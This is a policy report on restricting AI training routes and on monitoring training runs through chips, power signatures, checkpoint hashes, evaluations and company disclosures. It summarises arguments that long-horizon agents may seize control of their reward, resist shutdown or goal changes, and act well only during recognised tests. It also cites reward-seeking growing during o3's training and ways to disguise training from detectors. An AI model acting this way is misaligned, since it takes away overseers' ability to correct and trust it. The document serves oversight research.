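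Both companies have already begun to substitute. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta. The best models from different companies have similar abilities, so losing two teachers costs much less if a third is nearly as good. To deny Moonshot the route altogether, every company with a strong enough model would have to block it. (Moonshot has rejected suggestions that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, and credits changes to the architecture.)

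Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, Z.AI made up for some of its missing compute with better engineering.

The chip rule is harder to get around because it restricts an input that every route needs. A cluster of 750 H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would take about 13 months to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. The same cluster could complete a 10^23 FLOP run in four days, so the limit affects large pretraining runs far more than fine-tuning. Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, but a source said that the capacity available in China couldn't make up for what it might lose abroad.

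The leaders' newest models are also a shared input for the companies that follow them. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held their models back for six more months before release, Chinese developers would have no new models to learn from for about six months, so the gap might not shrink much. A restriction on American compute would reduce the United States' lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably wouldn't eliminate it.

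### The MIRI agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further and try to restrict every route at once. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit training runs, chips and research.

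It has two thresholds for training runs in general and a third for post-training, which Ruiloba Portilla puts at 10^23 FLOP. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The last column shows how long the largest permitted private cluster would need to reach each threshold at the same speed per chip as above:

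| Threshold | What the agreement requires | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring of larger runs | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, for post-training | no larger post-training runs | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | no larger training runs | 5 years |

The thresholds work well together, since someone with a private cluster could train a small model in secret but would need years to train one close to today's frontier. They are also far below the thresholds in current laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than existing legislation, and that experts disagree about whether to count post-training and inference.

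A separate limit on post-training makes sense because strong base models already exist, and governments cannot use a treaty to recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, and both are open models. A limit on pretraining alone would not affect developers who start from one of these models, because they can skip pretraining.

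The post-training limit would have stopped the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. But it would apply to few cases of distillation. By the estimates given earlier, distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and running reinforcement learning directly on that model each took less than 10^22 FLOP. If only the new training counts, neither run would even need approval. Developers could therefore still easily copy a reasoning skill from an existing model, even though the limit would make it hard to create a new one through large-scale reinforcement learning.

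Better algorithms are a more basic threat. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now will match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is above every threshold in current law. If efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it will match a run of 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, as well as research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

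Scher and colleagues need a legal ban on research because limits on chips can't stop it. Barnett, who co-wrote the proposal, had found that about half of the pretraining innovations he studied would have been possible with eight H100 chips, and the agreement allows 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. Every training route uses new ideas, so a ban on research is hard to replace, but it is also much harder to enforce than a ban on large clusters. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

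The agreement also lets people continue to use existing models, so they can still have those models reason for longer. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the thresholds remain useful because inference scaling plateaus, but that governments should account for the gains from inference when they set them. Scher and colleagues say their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that new capabilities or methods could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

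### Agents trained for long-term planning

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024) gives a different reason to restrict a training route. The paper is concerned with agents that choose plans by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. Long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that come only after many steps, is the standard way to train such agents.

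Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent trained to get as much reward as possible over a long period has a reason to secure control over the source of the reward, and to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal. A weak agent can't act on this, but a sufficiently capable one might. Tests don't solve the problem, because a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, while a test realistic enough to fool it could itself be dangerous. They conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

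If another training route led to exactly the same abilities, a rule meant to prevent those abilities would fail. A rule meant to address the danger Cohen and colleagues describe could still succeed, because that danger comes from what the agent is trained to pursue. Similarly, when governments banned lead in petrol, refiners found other ways to keep engines from knocking. Cars ran as well as before, and the ban achieved its purpose of removing lead from the exhaust.

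This defence only works if the replacement route doesn't produce the same disposition. Distillation is an obvious risk, since a student model trained to imitate a long-term planner may learn both how it plans and whatever it does to protect its goals. A developer could also train a model on short tasks only, then run it inside software that repeatedly asks it for the next step toward a distant goal. A rule that restricts the training procedure would not cover that system, even though the system might behave much like the agents the rule forbids.

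The case for restricting long tasks also depends on whether their length causes the problem. The o3 experiment didn't separate the effect of long tasks from that of varied or badly graded ones. If bad grading is the main cause, banning long tasks would sacrifice a lot of useful ability without fixing the grading. Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures could help lawmakers decide which part of reinforcement learning to restrict.

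Kaplan expects a loss cap to push developers toward more reinforcement learning. If it did, it would work against this proposal. A government that adopted both would have to limit reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which would leave developers fewer routes to any advanced ability.

The proposed ban would mean giving up more now than in 2024, because companies now sell agents that work on software for hours at a time, and reinforcement learning is hardest to replace for long tasks. Distillation could sometimes replace it, but the best teacher model would usually be a long-term planner itself. If no safer route can produce comparable agents, society would have to do without them under the ban, and its supporters would have to argue that avoiding the disposition is worth the loss.

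## What can a monitor of training runs observe, and what should it watch?

Any rule about training depends on someone finding out what developers do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have so far relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips on a scale from deployable today to speculative.

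The hardest case for a monitor is a model that becomes much stronger with no new pretraining. For example, a company could take a base model it already has, train it with reinforcement learning for three months using 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and at first use the result only internally. OpenAI's o3 may be a real example of this route, since its pretraining loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

### Chips and power

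A monitor can find out from the outside where the chips are. Fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023, so governments could soon keep a registry that follows each advanced chip from factory to scrapyard. They could also check a chip's location by timing its signed reply to a challenge from a server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

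Chip counts cover every training route, because every route needs chips. But they show only what a site could do, and they also reveal a country's computing capacity, including any that its military uses.

Electricity meters show whether a site is busy. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Ansari thinks such coarse monitoring could be deployed now, but total power use doesn't show whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation.

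### Training or ordinary use?

The pattern of power use over time is more informative. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Serving customers produces no such rhythm, because the mix of requests changes at every step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data with two power readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

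If the monitor judged every five-minute window separately, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site where no training is happening. Combining a whole day's readings allows a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre. It detects a regular cycle, so other work with a cycle similar to training's also triggers it.

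In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real hardware but only one chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier distinguished training, model use and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training came when the chip adjusted the model's parameters, because the current signal was quieter then than in the rest of the training cycle. Both teams also tested ways to disguise training, which made detection harder but slowed the training or increased the compute it needed.

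An inspector who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the operator's software but needs access to the building. The operator has reason to worry about that access. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a network's architecture, its parameters and users' text.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like use

Both methods are best suited to training that adjusts parameters continuously. Kimpson and colleagues simulated large synchronous runs and fine-tuning, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of fine-tuning. Their detection rates may not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and during that time the chips do the same work as when they run a model for customers.

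Writing may take most of the time even if it uses a minority of the operations. By the estimate used earlier for this kind of RL, writing an attempt takes 2 of the 8 operations per parameter per token. But a model writes tokens one after another, while it can process finished text in parallel. If the chips run at a tenth of the speed during writing, writing takes 20 units of time and the rest takes 6. A short recording made at a random moment would look like ordinary use about three times out of four.

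A longer recording would probably capture the updates too, but an inspector could still infer less about the model from it than from a recording of pretraining. For one long pretraining run, an inspector who knows the number of chips and the duration can estimate the compute, and from that roughly how capable the base model will be. No comparable rule exists for RL, whose effect depends on the tasks, the grader and the base model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, became far better at mathematics through RL that used only about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

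Chip activity is similar whether a company's model is answering customers, taking safety tests, writing data for a future model or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. These uses differ in whether the text later changes a model's parameters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching for changes to the parameters in a chip's memory, and estimates that this could be feasible in less than three years. It rejects the simpler test of checking numerical precision, because developers can also train at low precision. Memory monitoring would still not link synthetic text to a model trained on it months later on other chips.

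Providers' own records could help show what their chips were used for. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the major providers already count the tokens in every request, including hidden reasoning. If a company's chips can generate 100 trillion tokens a week and its customers pay for 60 trillion, an inspector would know that up to 40 trillion could have gone to something else, but not how much of that was RL.

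Fifteen of the 20 methods in the companion study build on products that companies already sell, but the study uses "deployable" to mean only that the technology exists. None would be adequate against a state that ran the models itself and wanted to deceive the monitor. Coarse power monitoring is deployable for training, but power monitoring of individual requests is still speculative. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven and agreed on five. Monitoring requests affects users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

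### Records and checkpoints

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of a training run without watching all of it. As Ansari describes the plan, software built into the chips would regularly save the model's parameters and compute a hash, a short code that changes if the parameters change but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors would later examine the logs of a sample of chips. The developer would supply a record of the training, and both sides would check it on a cluster they both trusted.

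The inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check whether they get the same parameters. If 5 percent of the segments in a record were false, repeating 60 segments chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.95^60). If the run had 10,000 segments of equal size, the 60 repeats would take 0.6 percent of the original run's compute. Ansari still places the approach in the research stage three years later. Chip-level operation counters are at the same stage, and Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely.

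The hashes cover any route that changes parameters on the monitored chips, including RL. But a segment of RL is harder to repeat, because the model's attempts depend on random choices and sometimes on websites or tools that have since changed. An inspector could reuse the recorded attempts and repeat only the update, but would then need another way to confirm that the model produced those attempts.

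*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes another test, checking whether the performance of pretraining checkpoints follows a scaling law, the smooth curve that relates loss to model size and data. A model that performs far better than its declared compute predicts would need an explanation, which might be undeclared training or a better algorithm. The paper also proposes that every model in large-scale use should have a declared training history, so that inspectors can work backwards from a model in use. For a model improved by RL, that history would have to cover the RL too.

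A loss curve reveals less than a checkpoint, but it still has commercial value. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that publishing the company's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. Full access to checkpoints would expose the parameters, which anyone could copy and run.

### Tests of the finished model

Capability tests work whatever the training route, and they are the most mature of these methods. They reveal little confidential information when the model is already public. Their main weakness for a monitor is that a test of a released model comes after the company has trained it and perhaps used it for months.

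The delay can hide a change in the pace of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval: 1.3 to 3 times). One could argue from public models alone that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

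Tests of finished models also reveal little about how a disposition arose. Apollo Research and OpenAI could show that reward-seeking grew during o3's RL only because they had checkpoints from different stages of the run.

### Hardware nobody watches

All the physical methods rest on the assumption that dangerous training needs a large, known site. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that better algorithms undermine this assumption in two ways. First, dangerous training on monitored clusters falls below the compute threshold, though governments can respond by lowering the threshold. Second, such training eventually fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If one consumer graphics card were enough, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

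Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's proposed agreement would leave outside monitored sites, can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today needs about 500 times as much. If efficiency improves 3 to 60 times a year, the range Barnett gives, a rough calculation suggests that gap would close in between 18 months and almost six years. It may close more slowly, since some of the largest gains appear only at large scale. But sixteen chips may already be enough for a skill that someone can distil from an available model.

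Running a dangerous model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run the result. Governments would then have to watch small clusters as well, and could never confirm that every copy was gone, because the parameters of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A model that was dangerous only when it reasoned at great length would be a partial exception, because the enormous inference compute would probably require a large site that governments already monitored.

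Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring. If they stopped trusting the monitors, they could demand to see every workload, which would mean losing privacy, or let rival inspectors confirm that the chips were switched off, which would mean losing the economic benefits of AI. The argument matters most to governments that want the option of stopping AI development. Barnett grants that it is less relevant to laws that mainly require companies to report.

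### More assurance, fewer secrets

An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, compares monitoring AI training with monitoring nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

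The article considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Detecting the clusters looks feasible, since a large one is about as hard to hide as a missile silo. But the same cluster may also do commercial work and intelligence analysis, and an inspector checking whether a run stayed below the limit may learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and how a laboratory organises its research.

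Better technology doesn't necessarily keep monitoring from revealing secrets. Suppose a sealed device reports only whether a site exceeded its limit each day. A year of these reports, compared with satellite pictures and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory ran its experiments, and the other side could reanalyse the stored reports later with better AI. The article therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state is still conjecture.

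RL gives the weakest outside signal of the training routes, so it requires the most intrusive inspection. A meter outside the building can detect the rhythm of pretraining, but distinguishing RL from ordinary use of a model may require access to a chip's memory, the training records or the text itself. A national regulator can inspect training this way more easily than a rival state because it can demand access and keep the results confidential, though it must still protect them from theft.

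### Watching the developer

Some proposals call for monitoring AI companies as well as their training runs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures that the company plans to publish regularly.

One measure is the share of AI research that AI leads, where leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic estimated this from internal messages and documents. The measure covers research on every training route, so a monitor could use it to anticipate faster progress across all routes, but not to identify which one will improve faster.

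Another measure is how well people oversee the company's AI agents. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. In August, automatic monitors checked more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. A low blocking rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss violations. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch would help to tell which.

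The third measure is how the company divides its compute. In one week in July, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research went to safety. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* adds that when work served safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of the total, which outsiders can compare with chip counts and power, but they can't easily check how the company divides it, for the same reason they can't distinguish RL from use.

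Companies still choose what to publish. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as these three.

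METR's separate review of Anthropic suggests what such access can achieve. METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied that revealing what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

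Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress (IFP), are less worried about secrets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they argue that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends, so publishing them would change little. They make an exception for some new breakthroughs. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's redactions fall under that exception without seeing the evidence.

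Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about what drives AI progress, including RL, but would not legally require it. They would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require companies to report confidentially to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also proposes thresholds for automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI. A regulator could confirm that move only with reliable figures on how the company divides its compute.

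### A stronger model with no new pretraining

In the imagined case, three months of RL turned an existing base model into a much stronger one for internal use. The different methods would have shown very different parts of this:

| What the monitor watches | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Chip locations and total power | Busy chips at a known site |
| Pattern of power use | Mostly text generation, perhaps with signs of updates |
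| Declared compute | Another 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the developer reported the RL |
| Pretraining loss | No change |
| Hashes of checkpoints | That the parameters kept changing, but not what the model learned |
| Tests of released models | Nothing until release, then the full gain |
| Share of research led by AI | Possibly faster research, once staff used the new model |
| Oversight of agents | Blocked actions by the new model, but not its general ability |
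| Division of compute | A shift toward RL, if the company listed it separately |
| Embedded evaluators | The gain and its cause before release, if they could test internal models |
| IFP's recommendations | Risk reports and incidents by law, and the role of RL only if the company volunteered it |

The long flat stretch that Zvi pointed out in OpenAI's loss curve shows how misleading that measure could be on its own. Somebody who watched only the curve would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. (A flat curve doesn't prove that OpenAI did no new pretraining, since a new base model can have the same loss as an old one.)

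A monitor limited to outside signals should therefore count all the compute at a site, including compute that appears to serve customers, and treat the total as a reason to ask questions. A monitor with inside access should test checkpoints throughout post-training. If a company had to run a fixed set of tests whenever its RL compute doubled, starting at 10^24 FLOP, the imagined run would have triggered five rounds of tests before it ended. The evaluators could have watched the ability grow and tested the same checkpoints for reward-seeking.
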